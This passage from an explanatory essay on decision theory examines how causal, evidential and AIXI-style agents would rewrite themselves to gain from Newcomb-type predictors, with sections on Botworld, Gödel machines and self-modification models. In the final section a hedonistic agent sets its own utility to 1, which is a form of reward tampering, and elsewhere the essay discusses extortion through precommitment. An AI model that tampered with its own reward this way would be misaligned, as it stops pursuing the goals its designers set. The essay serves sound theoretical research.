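But if the offer comes after the prediction, the causal agent has no reason to sign, even if it wishes it had signed before the prediction. Signing and one-boxing is then worth $1,000,000*p* − $300,000, while refusing and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so signing loses $301,000 for every value of *p*. Signing a free contract would still lose $1,000, as would a free rewrite of the agent's own code.

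### What the successor does

The contract changes the payoffs of one game and leaves the agent's decision procedure alone. An agent that can rewrite itself can prepare for every later game at once by choosing a successor, the procedure that will make its decisions from then on. Let *D* be a possible successor, and let *s* be everything that is already settled at the time of the change, including what predictors already know about the agent. CDT then picks

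$$D^{*}=\arg\max_{D}\sum_{s}P(s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid s,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{successor}=D)\big]$$

This is the CDT formula with the choice of a successor as the act, not a published definition. P(*s*) is the same for every *D*, so the formula ignores what predictors learned before the change and credits a successor only for what they learn afterwards as a result of it.

Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday and expects to meet three reliable predictors.

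| Predictor examines the agent | Predictor fills the box | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Thursday | One-boxes |
| Monday | Monday | Two-boxes |
| Monday | Thursday | Two-boxes |

The last row shows that the date of the examination matters, not the date the box is filled. The predictor fills the box after the change but relies on an examination from before it, so nothing the agent does on Tuesday can affect the contents.

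The successor may not know how old the predictor's information is. Let *q* be the probability that the information dates from after the change. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 with probability *q* and always gives up $1,000, so a causal agent will want its successor to one-box whenever *q* is above 0.1%. The successor will therefore take both boxes only if it is almost certain that the information predates the change.

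The same rule applies to copies. If somebody copies the successor after Tuesday and the two meet in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperate, because Tuesday's rewrite influenced how both of them play. If two copies are made on Monday and each rewrites itself on Tuesday, they defect against each other, because neither rewrite affected the other copy.

The agent also treats what it already knows when it changes itself as fixed. In counterfactual mugging, the successor hands over the $100 if the agent changed before learning how the coin landed and the predictor examined it after the change. If the agent already knew that the coin had come up heads, it builds a successor that refuses. The successor behaves much like the updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe, judging every rule from the standpoint of the day of the change.

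### Why it stops short of a timeless theory

An agent that follows Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, a forerunner of FDT, one-boxes no matter how old the predictor's information is. A causal agent can understand this theory and calculate what its followers earn, so one might expect it to adopt the theory outright.

A causal agent wouldn't turn itself into a timeless one, because it scores each possible successor by its own causal expectation. Suppose it foresees ten games, nine based on examinations still to come and one on an examination from last week. It treats the chance of a full box in the tenth game as a fixed *p*, whichever successor it picks. A timeless successor, which one-boxes in every game, is then worth $9,000,000 + $1,000,000*p*. A successor that two-boxes only in the tenth game is worth $1,000 more, so the causal agent picks that one.

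The predictor in the tenth game may have worked out last week which successor the agent would choose. In that case the agent finds the box empty and leaves with $9,001,000 in total. An agent that became timeless, as the predictor expected, would have left with $10,000,000. The causal agent can calculate this too, but when it changes itself, it regards the $999,000 difference as already lost.

Yudkowsky's claim is compatible with this. He argues that a causal or evidential agent, if given the option, would choose to imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems", which allows for exceptions.

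The successor is also exposed to threats made before the change, because it treats everything that happened before then as fixed. Suppose another agent has already committed to starting a ruinous war with any descendant of a causal agent unless that descendant hands over 99% of its resources. The commitment is fixed when the causal agent chooses its successor, so a successor that gives in scores higher than one that fights. This gives an extortionist a good reason to make the commitment, but the threat works only if the extortionist can find out, before the change, how the causal agent will choose. A timeless or updateless agent might refuse, which would make the threat unprofitable, though some proponents of this answer concede that their theories are not specified well enough to be sure.

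Under CDT, an agent should change itself if doing so has a higher expected value than staying the same, even if the change sometimes turns out badly. The agent therefore doesn't need the proof some sceptics want, that it could never make worse decisions after changing than before. But comparing successors across every problem an agent might meet is far harder than comparing them in ten games with known payoffs.

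### Good dispositions and good acts

Two-boxers say it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if the acts it later produces are irrational. So even if causal reasoning recommends becoming a one-boxer, they deny it follows that one-boxing was the right choice.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, conclude that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, quotes them and adds that two-boxers never had the option of taking a million, because it wasn't in the box when they chose. He prefers to say that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, since the one-boxer's choice does not cause the reward. On this view, it is rational for a causal agent to rewrite itself to qualify for a prize given to irrational agents.

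Chappell adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the consequences for him, and everybody can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Later, Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Everybody can see this too, and Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe anyway. Joe ignores the threat and both die. Taking the pill was sensible, but Chappell thinks ignoring this last threat was disastrously foolish.

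The opposing view, which Chappell attributes to the philosopher David Gauthier and to Yudkowsky, is that a rational agent acts on the dispositions it would wish to have. Yudkowsky describes Rachel, who two-boxes, and Irene, who one-boxes. Rachel envies only Irene's choice, and he thinks a rational person should never envy a choice alone, since she could have made it herself. Chappell answers that Rachel would like to have had a one-boxer's disposition while the predictor was looking and then to take both boxes, so she does not envy Irene's choice.

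Yudkowsky also denies that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he contrasts the predictor with a being that rewards people for having a certain gene, or for listing their options in English and picking the last alphabetically. Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning.

This is a good answer to some of the two-boxers' examples. Chappell imagines a demon that tortures everybody whose rational capacities exceed some low minimum. No choice would satisfy such a demon, so the example does little to show that one-boxing is irrational. The answer does not work for Joe's case, because Tom cares only about what Joe would do, not how he thinks. To defend Joe's last act, a follower of Gauthier has to say that ignoring threats was the best rule and that Joe was unlucky to meet a glitch. Defenders of FDT answer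 the example of the bomb in the box in the same way.

A commenter on Chappell's post suggests a game-theoretic solution. Joe needs Tom to believe that Joe will ignore threats. Once Tom believes this and adjusts his behaviour, Joe's best response is to act as Tom expects, so nobody has to act irrationally. This may hold in many bargaining situations, but it fails in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor believes that the player will one-box and has filled the box, the player's best response is to take both boxes.

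### One problem or two

Another way to reconcile the two judgements is to divide Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gathers its information. In the first stage, the player can still influence what the predictor puts in the box and should commit to one-boxing, but in the second it no longer can and should take both boxes. The dividing line is the same as in the successor's rule.

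The advice for the two stages does not conflict in practice, because a player never gets to follow both parts. If the first-stage commitment is binding, the player has no choice left in the second stage. If it is not binding, a reliable predictor will see that the player means to take both boxes, so the first-stage advice achieves nothing. The second-stage advice is therefore for players who missed the first stage, as the players in the original problem did.

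Two-boxers can also object that the argument from self-modification proves too much, because almost any change to oneself can be rational with suitable incentives. Yudkowsky reports their comparison with a superintelligence that pays a million dollars to people who believe that the sky is green. Someone who could adopt this belief at will might do so for the money, but the sky would still be blue. In the same way, a reward for becoming a one-boxer is not evidence that one-boxing is correct.

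One-boxers can respond by narrowing the argument to changes that benefit the agent across a wide range of situations, or to problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Believing that the sky is green fails both tests, while a policy of one-boxing passes the second and arguably the first. But the second test already assumes that the agent is as responsible for its predicted choice as for its actual one, which a causal theorist has no reason to accept. One can predict Joe's conduct as easily as a player's choice of boxes, so his case passes the second test too.

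Lewis tries to find some neutral ground and fails. He asks whether one-boxers could at least agree that a predictor might make irrational people rich. To test this, he imagines that the predictor changes sides and announces that it will fill the box for whoever makes the choice that is irrational *by evidential standards*:

- If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers find the million. One-boxing then has the higher evidential value, so it is rational after all.
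- If it is two-boxing, two-boxers find the million as well as the $1,000, so two-boxing is rational after all.
- If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational and the predictor never fills the box. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more, so they are not tied.

Each case contradicts itself, so no such predictor is possible. An evidential theorist can therefore consistently hold that nobody could get rich by being irrational, except by surprise. Lewis calls the dispute a standoff. The two-boxers' moral is true if they are right about rationality, but it cannot persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

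A later defence of two-boxing changes the measure of success. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, stages a debate between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, who comes to hold that the mark of rationality is creating wealth over the long run, not having it. Two-boxers create $1,000 more than they would have had by one-boxing, while one-boxers start out in front of a full box and leave $1,000 behind. Applied to self-modification, this measure would count the change before the examination as creating nearly a million dollars and the one-boxing that follows as wasting $1,000. (The application is not Gallow's.)

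### Whether the causal agent contradicts itself

One-boxers also argue that wanting to bind oneself is a sign of inconsistency. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. If a causal agent also needs to bind itself, its way of deciding may be flawed.

Yudkowsky uses the Allais paradox to show how inconsistent preferences can cost money. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose a roll of a hundred-sided die gives someone with both preferences a 34% chance of reaching a second round, where a switch determines whether they get the certain $2,400 or the gamble on $2,500. Before the roll, they will pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If they reach the second round, they will pay another penny to set it back, having spent two cents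 to leave the switch where it started.

A causal agent in Newcomb's problem shows a similar pattern. It pays $300,000 for the contract, and once the box is full it would pay up to $1,000 for a release. But nobody can drain its money simply by offering the two trades in turn. If the release surprises the predictor, the agent takes both boxes and ends up with more than the $700,000 it had expected. If the predictor foresees the release, it leaves the box empty, and an agent that knows this will not buy the contract.

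The causal theorist can also say that the agent's preferences, unlike those of Ulysses, never change. It prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout, and binds itself only to influence the predictor. Yudkowsky compares this with a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which Row moves first and Column replies. If both cooperate, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. But if Column exploits Row's cooperation, Column gets 4 and Row gets 1. Row foresees this and plays defensively, so both get 2. Column would gladly give up 0.2 for a device that prevents it from exploiting Row, because Row would then cooperate and Column would end up with 2.8 instead of 2. Column would do this to change Row's move, not because it fears that its own preferences will change.

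McClennen thinks such an agent still has a defect, since a *resolute* agent, which sticks to its plans without a device, would get the full 3. In the contract example, being resolute would save the causal agent $300,000. A causal agent can accept this as a reason to want to be resolute, and if it can rewrite itself for free, it no longer has to pay for a device.

Yudkowsky supports the charge by comparing outcomes. Players who resolved last week to one-box and players who decide to one-box at the table both find the million, because the predictor foresees both decisions. If the timing of the decision doesn't affect the outcome, a player who would decide differently at the two times is inconsistent. The causal theorist answers that the first player caused the million to be there and the second merely found it. Both sides agree about what each player wins, so they are again disagreeing about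 whether a choice should get credit for a prediction it did not cause. Yudkowsky admits at this stage that he has not yet made the case for judging by outcomes alone.

### Evidential agents change themselves too

Non-causal agents can also need self-modification as a remedy. In a case Yudkowsky calls *Newcomb's Soda*, experimenters give each participant one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Participants who got the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

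At the moment of choice, an evidential agent values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate and misses the $1,000. But a commitment made before drinking the soda is not evidence about which soda the agent will get, so at that point it values committing to vanilla at $501,000 and committing to chocolate at $500,000. An evidential agent that can rewrite itself beforehand therefore makes itself choose vanilla, at least for this experiment.

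Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and one took both, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first saying chocolate. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some one-boxers are not following EDT.

The next table compares the successors that a causal agent and an evidential agent would choose at the same moment, assuming the 90% figure also holds for commitments made after drinking the soda.

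| Problem | Causal agent's successor | Evidential agent's successor |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, examined after the change | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, examined before the change | Two boxes | One box |
| Soda drunk after the change | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Soda drunk before the change | Vanilla | Chocolate |

The two successors agree when the predictor's examination or the soda is still to come. When it has already happened, they disagree exactly as their makers do. Choosing a successor is one more act, and the agent scores it with the procedure it already has, so that procedure's assumptions carry over into the successor. An agent's willingness to become something therefore doesn't show what good reasoning recommends. If it did, good reasoning would recommend both one-boxing and two-boxing against a predictor with old information.

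A causal agent therefore turns itself into a one-boxer because doing so causes a predictor to pay, not because it has concluded that one-boxing is the better choice once the contents are fixed. Its successor may take one box without weighing the options, simply because the agent programmed it to. If the agent could suspend that instruction after the predictor had filled the box, and the predictor had not foreseen this, then by its original reasoning it should do so and take the extra $1,000.

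## Whether AIXI can represent a change to itself

A causal agent becomes a one-boxer by comparing possible successors and installing the one that earns the most. AIXI scores actions much as a causal agent does when fixed-contents programs hold nearly all the weight, but even its exhaustive search can't score this plan correctly. To do so, AIXI would have to work out what happens when another procedure makes its later choices, and its formula has no term for another procedure.

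### What the formula puts in the later steps

With two steps left, AIXI values a first action as follows, where P stands for the combined forecasts of its environment programs:

$$V(a_1)=\sum_{e_1}P(e_1\mid a_1)\Big[r_1+\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}P(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)\,r_2\Big]$$

Suppose the first action replaces AIXI with a successor *D*, which responds to the percept *e*₁ with the action *D*(*e*₁). The correct value is then

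$$V_D(a_1)=\sum_{e_1}P(e_1\mid a_1)\Big[r_1+\sum_{e_2}P(e_2\mid a_1e_1D(e_1))\,r_2\Big]$$

AIXI always calculates *V*, never *V_D*. The forum post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* points out that AIXI plans as if it will still be AIXI at every later step. *Embedded Agency* compares this kind of agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom because he isn't inside the game.

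The maximum in *V* is at least as large as the expected reward from anything *D* would do. So as long as AIXI's programs let its later actions take effect, it calculates no loss from installing a foolish successor. A rewrite can raise or lower the reward AIXI expects only through other effects on its percepts, for example because a predictor reads the code.

### Where AIXI's actions enter the world

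An environment program might avoid this problem by containing the agent. It would simulate the whole physical world, including the computer that runs some approximation of AIXI, and the simulated computer would produce the actions. Such a program doesn't need AIXI's input, so it returns the same rewards whichever action AIXI feeds in and cannot influence the choice. If programs of this kind hold 99% of the weight and forecast $1,000, they add $990 to the value of both one-boxing and two-boxing, and the choice depends on the other 1% of the weight.

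Only programs that use the input matter to the decision. A simple one might consist of the laws of physics plus code that overrides the machine's output port with AIXI's action. In that program, wrecking or rewriting the computer behind the port makes little difference as long as the port survives, because AIXI's actions come from outside the simulated physics.

Some defenders of AIXI reply that observation would correct this mistake. An AIXI that had studied physics, similar machines and its own hardware would find that its outputs are exactly what the hardware produces. A hypothesis that treated those outputs as exceptions to the laws of physics would then be needlessly complex. Even an AIXI that could predict only part of its own behaviour could describe its outputs more briefly, and would come to expect a destroyed machine to have no further effect on the world.

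This reply works for joint AIXI, whose programs have to output the agent's actions and gain weight by predicting them well. AIXI's programs receive the actions as input, so even perfect prediction saves no bits. If a program also uses its prediction in place of the input, it has no effect on which action AIXI chooses.

The defenders are right, though, that AIXI can learn a lot about its body. In the discussion under *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one of them imagines an AIXI with a camera and a mirror, which could learn about the camera, the wiring and the motors. He also finds that in a faithful simulation of the machine, simulated events would affect the voltage on its input wire but never its output wire, because AIXI's formula determines the output. Even if a laser cut the simulated machine in half, the formula would still determine the output. Another participant says that AIXItl, the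 bounded version of AIXI, might notice that its memory chips mirror its calculations, yet it would not pay a penny to protect them from a cosmic ray.

How much AIXI can learn depends on where its programs insert the action. Suppose somebody unplugs its robot arm and its actions stop having any effect. Programs that insert the action directly into the arm made the wrong forecast and drop out. The survivors insert it further back, nearer the computer, and AIXI can now foresee the effect of any change between that point and the arm, including new software that blocks its commands. But the insertion point cannot move back past AIXI's own calculation. For AIXI to foresee the effect of replacing the calculation, a program needs a special rule, such as "ignore the input once this code has changed". (This follows from the form of AIXI's programs, not from a published theorem.)

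The special rule takes extra bits to specify, and AIXI has little chance to gather evidence for it from its own case, since a permanent rewrite leaves no AIXI to learn from the result. Suppose programs with the special rule are 20 bits longer than programs without it, and a stranger offers AIXI $1 to install code that will later give away $1,000,000. AIXI then estimates the expected loss at about 95 cents and accepts the offer.

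Giving AIXI better hypotheses may not be enough for it to represent a change to itself. Reflective AIXI can consider environments that contain agents like itself, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* leaves open how Reflective AIXI would treat self-improvement, since the agent already has unlimited computing power.

### A game that requires a rewrite

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released Botworld, a toy environment that Soares and Fallenstein designed for studying self-modifying agents. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to fixed rules, and it contains robots that can inspect each other's code.

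One proposed Botworld game has two cells and lasts three steps. AIXItl controls a robot in the left cell, its home, because AIXI itself cannot run on a computer. A robot in the right cell carries a valuable item, and AIXItl gets a large reward if that robot ends the game in the left cell. The game works as follows:

1. AIXItl's robot has to enter the right cell.
2. The other robot waits until its visitor has been there for two turns, then inspects the visitor's code.
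3. If the code is exactly the smallest program that never does anything, the other robot moves left with the item. Otherwise it stays where it is.

To win, AIXItl's robot must move right and then replace its own code with the do-nothing program. Critics of AIXI argue that AIXItl would fail even if it knew the rules. They say it would find that the best program moves right and rewrites itself, and would then copy that program's behaviour by moving right and doing nothing from then on. But its robot would still contain AIXItl's code, which would keep computing that it should do nothing, so the other robot would stay put.

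Several readers objected that this misdescribes AIXI, which compares actions by their forecast rewards rather than finding a successful program and imitating it. If sitting still failed to bring the item, AIXI would discard the programs that had predicted it would. They added that if AIXI had an output that rewrote the robot, using that output would change the real robot, and the reward would follow.

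The objection is right about AIXI, although "imitates" fairly describes AIXItl, which follows one of its accepted decision programs. The appeal to learning is weaker, because the critics assume that AIXItl has already been trained, and no amount of experience helps if none of its outputs can change its code.

The result therefore depends on how AIXItl's outputs connect to the robot. If they reach only the motors, AIXItl cannot win, but neither could a person steering the same robot with a joystick. If one output installs the do-nothing program, AIXItl can win. An environment program only has to predict that the reward will follow this output, whatever the later inputs are. AIXItl does not need to predict the successor's choices, because the successor never makes any. So Botworld is better evidence about how AIXItl is usually connected than about how it calculates.

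*Failures of an embodied AIXI* warns that connecting AIXItl's output channel to its source code would produce an agent that is no longer AIXItl. Little of what is known about AIXItl would apply to this agent, and it might not keep a model of its environment. A commenter expects the agent to ruin itself quickly because it would start out knowing nothing about the effects of rewriting its code.

Another commenter proposes a safer arrangement. The machine saves a backup of AIXItl, runs whatever program AIXItl outputs until that program stops, and then restores AIXItl from the backup. For AIXItl, each program is one long action, so it can learn from experience what different programs achieve. In Newcomb's problem, it could output a program that runs on the machine while the predictor examines it, takes one box and then stops. If the machine restored AIXItl before the choice, a predictor that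 had found the backup could foresee two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty.

### Commitments within AIXI's reach

AIXI can commit to one-boxing without rewriting itself, by signing a contract that fines it for two-boxing. It still chooses its later actions, so the maximum over those actions in its formula is correct. It only has to learn that two-boxing after signing leads to a fine and that predictors fill the opaque box for players who have signed. Fixed-contents programs can represent both facts if AIXI signs before the prediction, because the contents may depend on earlier actions.

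If AIXI would otherwise two-box and find an empty box, it will therefore sign the $300,000 contract with the $2,000 fine, as a causal agent does.

The contract also makes AIXI easier to predict. One-boxing already paid more under action-dependent programs, and now it also pays more under fixed-contents programs. The predictor can therefore forecast one-boxing without comparing program lengths to within ten bits, unless programs that reverse the link between action and contents carry too much weight. AIXI can discover this reasoning without gaining a motive to prove it wrong.

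AIXI can, however, represent a physical restraint. Suppose it can lock its robot arm so that the arm will take only the opaque box. Its environment programs can predict that its later outputs will have no effect on the arm, and AIXI can test such predictions whenever something temporarily blocks its movements. If the predictor examines the lock and fills the box, AIXI values locking the arm at $1,000,000.

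AIXI could also install one-boxing code without understanding what the code will do. Suppose one of its outputs can rewrite the machine, and it has learned from watching other machines that predictors fill the box when they find one-boxing code. Let *s* be the share of its weight on programs in which its own later actions still take effect after the rewrite. In those programs it expects to take both boxes once the predictor has filled the opaque one. In the rest, the new code takes one. The rewrite is therefore worth

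$$1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000\,s$$

dollars, compared with $1,000 for keeping its code and two-boxing in front of an empty box. AIXI installs the new code for every value of *s*. If *s* is close to 1, it expects to collect $1,001,000, but the successor collects $1,000,000. (The calculation is an application of AIXI's formula, not a published result.) AIXI has changed the code because the predictor will read it, just as it might change a sign on its door. It has not decided that its later self should one-box, and the same error makes it accept the stranger's ruinous offer.

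If the predictor has already filled the box, fixed-contents programs give AIXI no reason to sign, lock or rewrite anything.

### The Gödel machine

In the agent that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed, rewriting is an ordinary part of the search. The initial code has one part that deals with the environment and another that looks for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the environment and its utility function. It carries out a rewrite at time *t* only if it has proved that

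$$u\big[s(t)\text{ with the switch on},\ Env(t)\big]>u\big[s(t)\text{ with the switch off},\ Env(t)\big]$$

Here *s*(*t*) is the machine's internal state, *Env*(*t*) is the environment's state, and *u* is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life. Turning the switch on runs the rewrite. Leaving it off continues the search, so the proof also shows that this rewrite is better than waiting for another one. The machine may change its utility function, but only if the change scores higher by the old function. It may delete its proof searcher in a world where the best course is to repeat one rewarding action forever. AIXItl also uses proofs, but it cannot modify its proof searcher.

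A Gödel machine will become a one-boxer if it has an axiom that a predictor will read its code and fill the box accordingly. The machine only needs to prove that the rewrite is worth more, without calculating what either version of its code would earn. A designer has to add the axiom about code-reading, because the environments in Schmidhuber's basic set-up respond only to the machine's outputs.

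Once the predictor has filled the box, the comparison changes. The same *Env*(*t*) stands on both sides of the inequality, and it includes the contents of the box. Switching to one-boxing would lose $1,000, so a machine with consistent and accurate axioms will not find the proof it needs. A machine that began with one-boxing code could prove that two-boxing earns $1,000 more and, if it had time, would turn itself into a two-boxer. The Gödel machine therefore treats settled facts as CDT does, and it arrives at the same kind of successor as a causal agent. (The application to Newcomb's problem is not Schmidhuber's.)

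The need for proof also rules out some good changes. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and the machine has to ignore changes it cannot prove are improvements. *Embedded Agency* mentions a related difficulty, the *Löbian obstacle*, which prevents an agent from consistently trusting a more powerful reasoner. A successor that simply takes one box avoids this problem because it does no reasoning the machine would have to trust. A successor that must work out how old each predictor's information is would be harder for the machine to approve.

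### Whose utility judges the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents another model, which makes self-modification explicit and does not require proofs. One part of each action affects the world, and the other specifies the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The model has three kinds of agent, which evaluate this choice differently.

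| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects later actions to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its current or its new policy |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its new policy |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that discovers a command for setting its own utility function to 1 in every situation. The hedonistic agent uses the command, because its future self will then rate everything as perfect. The realistic agent does not use it, because a player that no longer cares about winning will win fewer games. The ignorant agent is indifferent and may use the command by accident, because it does not foresee that the command will change its later moves.

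They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it changes into will also choose optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. They also note that agents built on a dualistic view are typically ignorant. AIXI is ignorant to the extent that its programs let its actions take effect after its code has changed.

These proofs assume *modification independence*, which means that percepts may depend on the agent's actions in the world but not on the policies it has installed. This excludes a predictor that reads the agent's code. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) keeps the assumption when it extends the model to agents that optimise imperfectly. Under this assumption, a realistic agent one-boxes without modifying itself if it believes a full box is much more likely after one-boxing.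 Otherwise it two-boxes, and it gains nothing by becoming a one-boxer.

We now drop the assumption. A perfect predictor reads the installed policy and then fills the box, and each agent regards the contents as fixed by the time it chooses. The results below follow from the definitions but are not in the paper.

| Agent | What it installs | What it expects | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A one-boxing policy | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
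| Ignorant | A one-boxing policy | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hedonistic | A utility function that is always 1 | The highest possible utility | Whatever its indifferent successor happens to take |

The realistic agent becomes a one-boxer because it correctly predicts what the new policy will do and what the predictor will pay for it. The ignorant agent installs the same policy while expecting to take both boxes, as AIXI does when *s* is 1. The stranger's offer of $1 distinguishes the two, since the realistic agent refuses it and the ignorant agent accepts. The hedonistic agent may or may not become a one-boxer, because it doesn't need the predictor's money once every outcome gets the highest score.

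The theorem about realistic agents no longer holds in this case. When the boxes are on the table, the one-boxing successor leaves $1,000 behind, which is not optimal under the original utility function.

Self-modification can also prevent an agent from learning to one-box by trial and error. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may remove its own exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. A two-boxer that relied on Thompson sampling might therefore remove the sampling before discovering that one-boxing earns more.
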